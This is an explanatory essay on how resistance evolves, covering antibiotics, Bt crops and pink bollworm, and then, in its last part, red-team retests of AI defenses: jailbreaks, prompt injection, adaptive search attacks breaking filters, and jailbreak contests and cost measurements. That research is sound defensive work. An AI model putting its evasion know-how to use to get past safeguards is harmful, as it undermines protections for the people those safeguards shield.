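Enne and colleagues attribute the British result mainly to genetic linkage. The most common sulfonamide resistance gene sat on large plasmids, rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another, and at least some of these plasmids also carried resistance to other drugs. Treating a patient with one of those drugs therefore favored bacteria that also resisted sulfonamides, so the gene was useful far more often than sulfonamide prescriptions alone would suggest. Pennings adds that farmers kept giving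 sulfonamides to animals, and that the gene may have harmed the bacteria little or not at all.

The Finnish study had no comparison country, which leaves some doubt about how much of the fall in resistance came from the guidelines. *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* reports that macrolide resistance in the same species declined in Italy while use stayed about the same. It also cites a study from Slovenia, where use fell and resistance rose. Strains of streptococci spread and decline for reasons other than antibiotic use, and a resistant strain may have been disappearing in Finland anyway.

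In a better-designed Swedish trial that Pennings describes, one county cut its trimethoprim use by about 85% for two years while a neighboring county did not. Resistance fell slightly in the first county and rose slightly in the second, a disappointing result for such a large cut.

Other drug withdrawals worked much better. Denmark banned avoparcin, a drug for farm animals, in 1995. Resistance in one species of bacteria from chickens fell from about 75% to 40% the next year, 20% the year after, and eventually below 5%. Vietnam replaced the malaria drug piperaquine in 2020, and resistance dropped from above 80% to almost nothing in a year and a half. In Malawi, resistance to chloroquine, an older malaria drug, took about a decade to disappear. Pennings thinks this is probably because piperaquine resistance harms the parasite more than chloroquine resistance does.

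Pennings also compared 19 European countries between 2011 and 2021. *E. coli* resistance to quinolones, the antibiotic family that includes ciprofloxacin, fell in 15 of the 16 countries that used less of these drugs and rose in all three that used more. The pattern is strong, but the countries are not fully independent tests because bacteria cross borders. Pennings deliberately chose success stories and warns that researchers may never publish the failures, so the examples show that resistance can be reversed but not how often this happens.

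### Counting resistance year after year

A health service can't rely on the test a drug passed when regulators approved it, so surveillance programs test bacteria from patients year after year. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the main global system. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance increased in more than 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations WHO tracked, typically by 5% to 15% a year.

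The global average of one in six combines very different resistance rates. CIDRAP's *WHO: Antimicrobial resistance is widespread globally and increasing* (2025) reports resistance in one in three urinary infections but only one in 125 cases of gonorrhea. Resistance to a new drug could rise from one in a thousand cases to one in two without changing the global average much.

Surveillance data are also sparse where resistance seems worst. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) gives estimates for 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug in 2023, but tracks trends for only 16. Almost half of all countries sent no data that year, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable figures. Poorer countries often test only the sickest patients in large hospitals, which can make resistance look more common than it is.

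In November 2026, WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) still cited the 2023 figure that only 36% of countries reported having a national laboratory equipped to test for the selected bacteria and fungi. If one case in a thousand is resistant, a country must test about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding even one, so many countries will probably miss new resistance in its early stages.

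Deaths are even harder to count. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and contributed to 4.71 million. The first figure compares the real world with one in which the usual drugs could treat every resistant infection, and the second with one in which those infections never happened. The first figure better measures what antibiotics have lost, and Naghavi and colleagues expect it to reach 1.91 million in 2050.

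Deaths from antibiotic resistance and the level of resistance can move in opposite directions. Between 1990 and 2021, these deaths fell by more than half among children under five, which Naghavi and colleagues attribute to the prevention of infections. Deaths rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

The estimates cover 204 countries and territories, including some with no data, for which a statistical model supplies the figures. A recent study suggests such models can be far off. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes how researchers followed almost 9,500 patients with severe infections caught in 41 Asian hospitals. Resistance accounted for 19.8% of the deaths, compared with 10.5% in earlier modeling. These infections were among the most serious a hospital patient can get, so the global total isn't necessarily too low by the same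 factor.

Even a successful cut in antibiotic use might save fewer lives than these totals suggest. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, estimate that 10% lower use worldwide would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths a year, about 3% of the 1.14 million. They inferred this from differences between countries, and those with the weakest health systems supplied the least data.

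### Selection without planning

Human attackers can prepare for a defense before it hurts them, as the Germans did with 3-cm radar in 1944, but bacteria cannot anticipate a drug. A resistance mutation may exist before the drug arrives, but it spreads only if it already helps the cells that carry it, either against a drug in use or in some other way. Keeping a new antibiotic secret would therefore not help, and neither would randomizing its use, as airport police randomize their schedules against attackers who watch them.

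This lets doctors use two drugs at once, a tactic that works less well against human attackers. Suppose an infection has a billion cells, and one in a million resists each drug. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, about 1,000 cells would survive either drug alone, but the chance that even one would survive both is about one in a thousand. A bacterium that resists only one of the drugs dies before it can acquire the other mutation, whereas a burglar facing two locks can learn to open them one at a time.

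HIV, a virus, evolves in much the same way as bacteria. Early patients took one, two or even three drugs of the same class, and resistance developed quickly in almost all of them. Pennings reports that resistance became much less common once doctors combined drugs from different classes in the mid-1990s. Tuberculosis patients also take several drugs together, but resistance can develop if treatment is interrupted. In the 1990s, New York City improved infection control and hired workers to watch patients take their pills, and the resistant share of cases fell.

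Gene sharing weakens the protection that drug combinations offer. A single plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs and pass from one species to another, so a bacterium can gain in one step resistance that would otherwise take several mutations over generations. Human attackers also share tools, but they choose what to share and with whom. A bacterium can receive resistance to a drug it has never been exposed to and keep it because the same plasmid protects it against a drug it is often exposed to.

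Bacteria can also lose a method that people would keep. A thief who learns to pick a lock still knows how years after everyone has changed to another type, and can write the instructions down. But a resistance gene that slows growth tends to become rarer when the drug is no longer used, because bacteria without the gene reproduce faster. The same process in malaria parasites is why chloroquine could become effective again in Malawi after the country stopped using it.

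## Insect-resistant crops planted to slow resistance

From the first commercial season of Bt crops, in 1996, American regulators planned for insects to become resistant to them. These genetically engineered plants carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain caterpillars and beetle larvae when they eat it. Farmers who planted Bt cotton also had to plant some ordinary cotton nearby as a refuge, where insects with no resistance could survive and breed. The rule gave up some protection in the first year so that the rest would last longer.

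### One insect in a million

Every insect carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a version called r protects against the Bt protein and makes up 0.001 of all copies. If insects mate at random, then

two copies of r: 0.001², or one insect in a million

one copy of r: 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about one insect in 500

Resistance is recessive if an insect needs both copies to survive on the crop.

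Suppose a billion insects hatch in a region planted entirely with Bt cotton, and the crop kills all but about 1,000 of them. The survivors can mate only with each other, so all their offspring inherit two copies of r, and the crop is useless against the next generation.

If refuges cover 20% of the land, about 800 resistant insects survive on the Bt cotton and 200 million insects survive in the refuges. Nearly every survivor from the crop therefore mates with an insect that has no copy of r. Their offspring inherit one copy each and die if they feed on Bt cotton. The frequency of r still rises, but very slowly. If q is the frequency and R is the refuge's share of the land,

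new frequency ≈ q + q² × (1 − R) / R

which takes it from 0.001 to 0.001004 in one generation.

The strategy also needs a high dose of the protein, enough to kill insects with one copy of r. The table gives the number of generations until more than half of all insects can survive on the crop. In the last column, the dose is too low, so half of the insects with one copy survive.

| Refuge | Only insects with two copies survive | Half of those with one copy survive too |
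|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 59 | 4 |
| 20% | about 260 | 7 |
| 50% | about 1,010 | 18 |

For an insect with five generations a year, a 20% refuge keeps the crop working for about 50 years with a high dose and less than 18 months with the lower dose. The difference is so large because insects with one copy of the resistance gene outnumber those with two by about 2,000 to one at the start. These figures are based on the assumptions that insects mix freely before mating and that resistance does them no harm.

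As with antibiotics, resistance is hard to detect before it becomes common. With a high dose and a 5% refuge, only one insect in 600 can survive on the crop after 55 generations, but four generations later most can.

According to Knowable Magazine, the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik at first rejected models in which extremely high doses slowed the evolution of resistance. In line with those models, the bacteria on Baym and colleagues' plate failed to adapt when they met the highest dose first. The US Environmental Protection Agency counts a Bt crop as high-dose if it kills at least 99.99% of susceptible insects (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2017). A dose that kills a smaller share will probably also spare many insects with one copy of r.

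### Pink bollworm in Arizona

The pink bollworm is a caterpillar that eats the seeds inside cotton bolls, where insecticide sprays hardly reach it. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) rates the risk of resistance in Arizona as high. The insect has five generations a year there and feeds mainly on cotton, and more than half of the state's cotton has been Bt cotton since 1997. In 1997, modelers warned that pests could become resistant to Bt crops in as little as three years.

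In 1997, researchers estimated the frequency of resistance genes in Arizona's pink bollworms at 0.16, far above the 0.001 in the example. Ordinary cotton averaged 37% of the state's cotton area over the next several years. By the calculation above, most of the insects should have become resistant within seven generations with a refuge of that size. Instead, the frequency fell in 1998 and never returned to its 1997 level.

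The calculation fails here because resistance harmed the insects. In experiments, resistant pink bollworms had only 46% of the reproductive success of susceptible ones on ordinary cotton. On Bt cotton, which still weakened them, they had 16%. Susceptible insects have a success of 1 on ordinary cotton and zero on Bt cotton. Averaged over the land, resistant insects do better only if

0.46 × R + 0.16 × (1 − R) > R

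which requires a refuge smaller than about 23%. According to Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, ordinary cotton covered more than 25% of Arizona's cotton area every year from 1996 to 2005.

The rules alone don't explain this. The International Cotton Advisory Committee (ICAC, 2007) describes an option that let American farmers plant as little as 4 hectares of unsprayed ordinary cotton for every 100 hectares of Bt cotton. Many Arizona farmers probably planted more than they had to.

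In 2006 Arizona began replacing its refuges with sterile moths, which aircraft dropped over the cotton fields. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring, so the method can work even if resistance isn't recessive. Tabashnik puts the total released by 2014 at 11.4 billion moths. Bt cotton helped by keeping the wild population small enough for the sterile moths to outnumber it.

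In 2005, inspectors found an average of 15 larvae per 100 bolls of ordinary cotton. From 2010 to 2018 they found none in 86,413 bolls, and in 2018 the government declared the pink bollworm eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* describes the wider eradication program as driven by growers, who had been losing about $32 million a year to the insect.

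### Pink bollworm in India

India's rules required a larger refuge than the American minimum, but few farmers planted one.

| | Arizona | India |
|---|---|---|
| First legal Bt cotton | 1996 | 2002; a version with two Bt proteins in 2006 |
| Ordinary cotton grown | more than 25% of cotton area until 2005 | 6% in 2019, against a required 20% |
| Resistance to the first protein | no lasting increase | found in insects collected in 2008 |
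| Resistance to both proteins | none | widespread by 2015 |
| Pink bollworm in 2018 | eradicated | widespread and resistant |

Resistance to the first protein therefore took about six years, and resistance to the two together about nine. Both figures may be slightly misleading. Farmers in western India reportedly grew Bt cotton illegally for several years before 2002, so the insects could begin adapting earlier. Resistance to the first protein had appeared by 2008, so from then on many insects faced only one effective protein in the two-protein cotton. *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, a study of farms in the Ballari district, found that the benefits of Bt cotton shrank in its second decade and that farmers suffered massive losses to the pink bollworm.

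The two countries differed in more than their refuges. Najork and Keck (2022), in *Mistranslating refuge crops*, put the average cotton farm at about 530 hectares in the United States and 1.5 in India. American farmers also had crop insurance, which Indian farmers lacked.

Indian officials weakened the refuge policy too. In 2009 they allowed pigeon peas as a refuge crop, which helps against another bollworm but not the pink bollworm, which doesn't feed on pigeon peas. Some farmers who followed the rules got bad seed. Down To Earth's *Study points to quality issues in Bt cotton seeds* reports that 12 of 30 refuge packets bought in 2015 contained Bt seeds, and that more than 75% of the seeds germinated in only nine packets.

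Fabrick and colleagues conclude that management, rather than the insects themselves, explains the different outcomes across countries. The pink bollworm is probably native to the region around India and could be more genetically varied there, but they found that mutations in the same two genes were associated with resistance in laboratory strains from the United States and China and in insects from Indian fields. Resistance to the first protein was also generally recessive in all three countries.

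China provides better evidence that refuges mattered, because their size changed within one region. In the Yangtze River Valley, refuges of ordinary cotton made up more than 37% of the cotton crop until 2006, when they dropped to 16%. *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China* reports that the first signs of resistance appeared two years later.

Farmers then began buying second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton because it was cheaper, apparently without knowing that it would affect resistance. About a quarter of this seed grows into plants without the Bt protein. The insects' susceptibility recovered between 2011 and 2015, according to Fabrick and colleagues. The Arizona threshold of 23% fits this history well, although resistance may not have harmed Chinese insects exactly as much as Arizona insects.

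### A dose that was too low

The western corn rootworm is a beetle whose larvae eat the roots of maize. Companies introduced Bt maize against it in 2003, but none of the available Bt proteins reached a high dose. Gassmann (2021) reports in *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* that Iowa farmers saw severe root damage in 2009 and that tests confirmed resistance. The rootworm has one generation a year, so resistance took about six generations to appear. The table's last column gives seven generations for a 20% refuge.

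The match is partly luck, because the rootworm's situation differed from the example in several ways that would each have sped up resistance. Resistance genes were much more common at the start, with an estimated frequency of 0.05 to 0.20. Most adults move only about 40 meters a day, and females often mate near the plant where they emerge, so many resistant beetles never met a beetle from a refuge. Farmers also planted fewer refuges than the rules required.

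*Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* found that more larvae survived on the Bt maize when they came from fields where farmers had grown it for more years. Rootworms later became resistant to the other Bt proteins too. A newer maize adds RNA interference, which switches off a gene the insect needs. However, *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2025) found more root damage to this maize where rootworms already resisted Bt.

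A large refuge can make up for a low dose. Australian farmers grew cotton with one Bt protein from 1996 to 2003 with a 70% refuge, then switched completely to cotton with two. The country's two main bollworm species were still susceptible to both proteins more than a decade later. In the United States, where the minimum refuge was 4% and farmers grew one-protein and two-protein cotton side by side for eight years, a related bollworm became resistant to both proteins. The species differ, so the refuge may not explain all of the difference in resistance.

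### The global count

Tabashnik, Carrière and colleagues keep a global count of resistance to Bt crops. Each case covers one pest species, one country and one Bt protein. They call resistance practical if more than half of the insects in a population are resistant and the crop has become less effective in the field. They call a case an early warning if the insects have become measurably less susceptible but there are no reports that the crop has become less effective.

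Data up to 2020 included 26 cases of practical resistance, 17 early warnings and 30 cases with no decrease in susceptibility. Tabashnik's August 2024 update listed 80 cases, 30 of them practical resistance. *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 35 cases of practical resistance, in 11 species and eight countries.

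The count doesn't measure the share of farmland affected, because resistance in only some of a country's pest populations counts as a case. Pests that are still susceptible may also become resistant later. Even so, many pests have adapted much more slowly than early models predicted. In their 2017 review, Tabashnik and Carrière found 17 cases with no loss of susceptibility after an average of 10.6 years.

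The review also supports the theory about dose. High-dose crops were involved in nine of the 13 cases with no loss of susceptibility for which there was enough information, but in none of the 17 cases of practical resistance or early warning.

### What a refuge costs and who pays

Suppose Bt cotton saves a region $100 million a year if farmers plant nothing else, and $80 million if they keep a 20% refuge. A snapshot estimate in the first year favors planting only Bt cotton. If resistance makes the cotton stop working after six years, the total savings will be $600 million. With the refuge, total savings pass $600 million after seven and a half years and reach $1.6 billion if the cotton keeps working for 20. A 20% refuge is worthwhile if it makes the crop last at least 25% longer, ignoring any preference for earlier savings.

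This trade depends on susceptible insects from the refuge mating with resistant ones and producing susceptible offspring. The same approach would not work against burglars, because leaving a fifth of houses unlocked would not make them worse at picking locks.

An individual farmer has much less reason to accept the trade. On a 1.5-hectare farm, a 20% refuge leaves 0.3 hectares open to bollworms. The farmer bears the resulting loss alone, while every farm the moths can reach shares the benefit. If there are 1,000 similar farms nearby, one farmer who skips the refuge avoids the whole loss and shrinks the area's total refuge by only 0.1%. Mohan (2018), in *Refuge-in-bag for Bt cotton*, reports that Indian farmers avoided refuges to get the most from their land, and that the pressure was strongest on small farms. Najork and Keck think it unfair to blame the farmers, given the government's mistakes.

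Compliance was better in the United States but still incomplete. ICAC reports that every American grower of Bt cotton planted a refuge in the first year, but that compliance dropped by 5% in each of the next two years and never returned to 100%. In Arizona, 70% to 100% of Bt cotton fields complied, depending on the region, according to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*.

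Refuges don't always cost farmers money, even in the short run. Tabashnik and Carrière cite an estimate that American growers gained $4.3 billion from planting ordinary maize as a refuge for the European corn borer, a moth, because the seed was cheaper and Bt maize on neighboring land had made the moth rarer everywhere. For rootworms, *Too much of a good thing* (2025) used 12 years of field trials and farm surveys from ten states and found that farmers tended to plant more Bt maize than was profitable.

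Seed companies can also remove the farmer's choice by mixing ordinary seed into every bag of Bt seed. The mixture has a drawback when insects crawl from plant to plant, because they may get a weak dose by feeding on both kinds. Mohan cites models in which mixed seed makes resistance evolve 2 to 4.5 times as fast in such insects. Mixed seed is better suited to the pink bollworm, because each larva completes its development inside one boll.

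India ordered companies to start selling mixed bags in 2016, with 5% to 10% ordinary seed. That is well below the 25% that reversed resistance in China and the 23% threshold from Arizona, so it would probably not restore susceptibility in India, where resistance is already widespread.

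## Defenses of AI models retested by attackers who know them

AI developers can learn how attackers might respond to a defense by asking researchers to attack it before criminals do. This can be faster than it was with Bt crops, where regulators and farmers waited years to learn how insects would respond. Since 2018, researchers have retested dozens of published defenses by attacking them, and most worked far less well than their designers had reported.

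Two kinds of attack matter most for language models, the programs behind chatbots. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as explain how to make a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or web page.

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models, to estimate how well a defense works at one point in time. In an adaptive test, attackers study the defense, watch how it responds and revise their attacks. The two tests can give very different results, especially if the designers used the static test's list to build the defense.

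### Image classifiers

The early retests concerned image classifiers, which are programs that recognize objects in images. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how each small change to the image affects the classifier's error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to attackers but left most of the classifier's weaknesses in place. They found other ways to estimate the gradient, and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. Under these attacks, four of the seven, tested on their own, classified no images correctly.

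Designers responded by running adaptive tests themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defenses and broke all of them, cutting accuracy well below the reported level, in most cases to that of an undefended classifier.

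Many of the designers had tested their defense with an attack that beat an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. An attack reused this way is a fixed attack, even if it was adapted to the earlier defense. The attacks that worked were also simpler than the ones the designers had tried, so the designers' attacks did not fail for lack of advanced tools.

### Twelve defenses of language models

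*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defenses of language models. Three add instructions to the model's input, for example by marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) or repeating the user's request after any outside material (prompt sandwiching). Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate programs that look for attacks and block them. The last two rely on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about.

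For each defense, the researchers chose from four families of attack the ones they expected to work best. The first follows gradients, as in the image work. The second trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. The third is an automated search in which a language model keeps revising its most promising attempts. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses for $20,000 in prizes.

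The table shows results for seven of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks while reading material that an attacker has tampered with. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search could make up to 800 tries per scenario. The last column gives the median number of tries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Defense | Chores completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Tries to first success |
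|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The other five defenses did no better. The reported success rate of fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Attacks on the remaining four succeeded in at least 96% of cases or in every case the researchers tried.

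PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the model completed only 39% of its tasks with it, compared with 74% without any defense. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if it were adjusted to interfere less.

Nasr and colleagues also report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defenses, while their search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from attacks on the MetaSecAlign model with Spotlighting added, where they succeeded only 5% of the time without it. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attacks. A low success rate for fixed attacks can therefore be due mostly to the underlying model rather than the added defense.

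Static tests also couldn't show whether any defense helped OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, because the fixed attacks never worked on it, even without a defense. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. This drop is the study's clearest sign that a prompting defense helps somewhat, though Nasr and colleagues think a larger attack budget would raise the success rate.

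The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favors people because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. By 2025, a general-purpose search was beating some human contestants, and the language models that drive such searches have improved considerably since.

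### More knowledge or more tries

An attacker can gain from knowing the defense or from trying more often. On the Llama 3.3 model, the search beat the MELON defense 76% of the time without a description of how it worked and 95% of the time with a full one. This suggests that keeping MELON secret helped only a little.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also separates the effect of general effort from the effect of adapting to a defense. The researchers tested eight defenses of agents, which are models that use tools such as email or payment systems. One defense is a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. Against this filter, 24% of attacks succeeded when they were optimized against an undefended agent, and 76% succeeded when they were also optimized against the filter.

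Adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defenses. One of the two agents had resisted 91% of plain attacks without any defense. The adapted attacks were much stronger than the plain ones, so the defenses did not necessarily weaken the agent. Zhan and colleagues used two small models and 100 test cases, gave the attacker full access to the model and the defense, and did not test defenses in combination.

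Newer models resist attacks much better, at least when attackers can't see inside them. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, had three leading models attack and defend in 21 scenarios. The attacker revised its approach after each reply. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

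Repetition could explain much of that increase. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing. The defending models also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't use earlier attempts to recognize an attack. To measure adaptation separately, researchers would need to compare these attackers with others who made 15 tries without seeing the replies.

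The averages also hide weaknesses in particular scenarios, which matter more than the average to an attacker who can choose the scenario. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4. But in one scenario, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that for more than half of the models Cisco tested, attack success rates for single messages and for whole conversations differed by at least 15 percentage points. Longer attacks didn't always work better, since three Amazon models held up better in conversations than against single messages.

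### Training against a moving attacker

Training a model on known attacks can prepare it for similar ones, because language models usually handle new examples well if they have seen enough like them. However, attackers look for attacks that are not similar, and the more thoroughly a model learns the old attacks, the more reason they have to do so.

A method by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, one of the nine defenses in the 2018 retest, puts the attacker inside the training process. For each image, the computer searches for the allowed change that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to reduce that error. It repeats this throughout training, so the attacks change as the classifier does. The aim is to find

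the classifier that minimizes the average, over all images, of (the largest error that an allowed change can cause)

The computer prepares for the attackers' best response, as the airport police do when they choose a schedule. Training on a fixed list, by contrast, relies on attackers keeping their old methods.

The classifier trained this way got 47% of images right under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims. A related defense relied partly on attacks prepared in advance against another classifier, and on quicker, weaker attacks during training. Its accuracy under attack was 15%, even though attackers could change each pixel by only half as much.

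Adversarial training needs a good attack, because the classifier never learns to correct mistakes that the attack misses. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defenses designed to strengthen this training left classifiers less robust than the training alone would have.

Even 47% is far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary classifier achieves on unaltered images, and it applies only to the changes allowed in training. For images, researchers can set a clear limit, such as changing each pixel by no more than about 3% of its range. Text has no obvious equivalent because an attacker can rewrite an entire message, so training on text can cover only the attacks found by the search used in training.

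### Attackers with a limited number of tries

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when the defense was a filter, a score showing how suspicious each attempt looked. They wanted to know whether a defense could withstand a strong attacker at all, not how much work it took to break, which is similar to how cryptographers test ciphers. They think a defense shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on ordinary rented computers.

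But real attackers may not get unlimited tries, and the contest results show why this matters. In one scenario, 11.1% of the submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. With MELON added, 0.4% did. If every submission had the same chance, an attacker would need about 26 tries for a 95% chance of success without MELON and about 750 with it. (This was one of MELON's better results. With one version of GPT-5, the success rate rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%.)

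Now suppose that each failed try carries a 2% risk that the company identifies the attacker and blocks them for good.

| | Chance of success per try | Success with unlimited tries | Success before being blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 11.1% | 100% | 86% |
| MELON | 0.4% | 100% | 17% |

MELON would show no benefit in a test with unlimited tries, but here it prevents about four fifths of successful attacks. The benefit shrinks if attackers can return under new names, since they would then need about six identities on average to succeed. It disappears if they can practice unobserved. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested are public, so attackers can run their own copies.

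Whether attackers can realistically make unlimited attempts therefore depends on how they get access and whether anyone monitors them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, 2026) reports an automated attack that got past leading classifiers that had survived thousands of hours of human testing. The attack set off many warnings along the way, so defenders should look for patterns across many interactions.

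Many attackers also never adapt. Nasr and colleagues expect filters to stop some opportunists, such as people who copy an attack from the internet. If 95 of every 100 attackers are opportunists, a filter that stops only them prevents 95% of attempts. That is excellent protection against spam but much less reassuring for weapons, where one of the other five attackers could cause most of the harm.

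### Hours and dollars to the first break

A defense that attackers can eventually break may still take them a lot of effort to defeat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this effort by timing its own experts as they look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes and the second in a little over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

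AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no measure would have shown no progress. Time to first break does show progress, but the 10-minute result relied on an attack that was already public, while the 7-hour result required a new one. Once someone publishes a new attack, others may be able to repeat it in minutes unless the company fixes the weakness. The measure reflects the effort needed to discover an attack, which can be far greater than the effort needed to reuse it.

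The time needed to break a system also depends on the attackers' skill, which changes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on AISI's team, called this time a rough metric and said that the team's methods had become more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress. The 40-fold increase may therefore understate how much the defenses improved. Better attackers might also later break the second system in much less than 7 hours.

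Greater capability alone did little to make models harder to break. In a public contest, models' scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI attributes the gains in resistance mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. That investment has been uneven. Davies reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones.

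The nonprofit FAR.AI measures in dollars how hard a model is to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of using FAR.AI's own automated toolkit to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
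| Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than about $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort to improve on the toolkit. Expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI tested a selection of known techniques, so $14,000 is a lower limit for that kind of search, and another kind of attack could be cheaper.

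Stronger safeguards are more valuable on a model that can do things the others can't, because attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. If all four models could help equally with an attack, anyone refused by Claude could get that help from Grok for $58, and raising the cost of Claude's help from $14,000 to $140,000 would protect nobody.

AISI makes a related argument for protecting the most capable models even though others will catch up. It expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, and some of those later models will have weak safeguards or none. Good defenses on the leading models delay the point when people can use that ability without strong safeguards, which gives society time to prepare. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Like the advantage the Allies gained from 10-cm radar, it is temporary, and its value depends on how defenders use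 it.

### Public contests against one defense

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published unusually detailed results for one defense, a set of classifiers that screen conversations for forbidden material. The classifiers are separate models trained on examples that Claude writes using a list of what is and isn't allowed. Developers can update the list when a new kind of attack appears.

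Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds of testing by outsiders. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, so a five-day test would have missed the four participants who did so in the last two. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

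The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the successor system, which examines both sides of a conversation together, as well as the model's internal activity. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

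That result alone is weak evidence that the new system is stronger. The public contest produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If testers found them at the same average rate in the new system, they would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Screening both sides together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human testing, which is more direct evidence.

Some jailbreaks also make a model less useful. Anthropic found that certain methods reduced Claude's score on hard science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But the answers AISI obtained with its universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so skilled attackers can probably avoid most of this loss.

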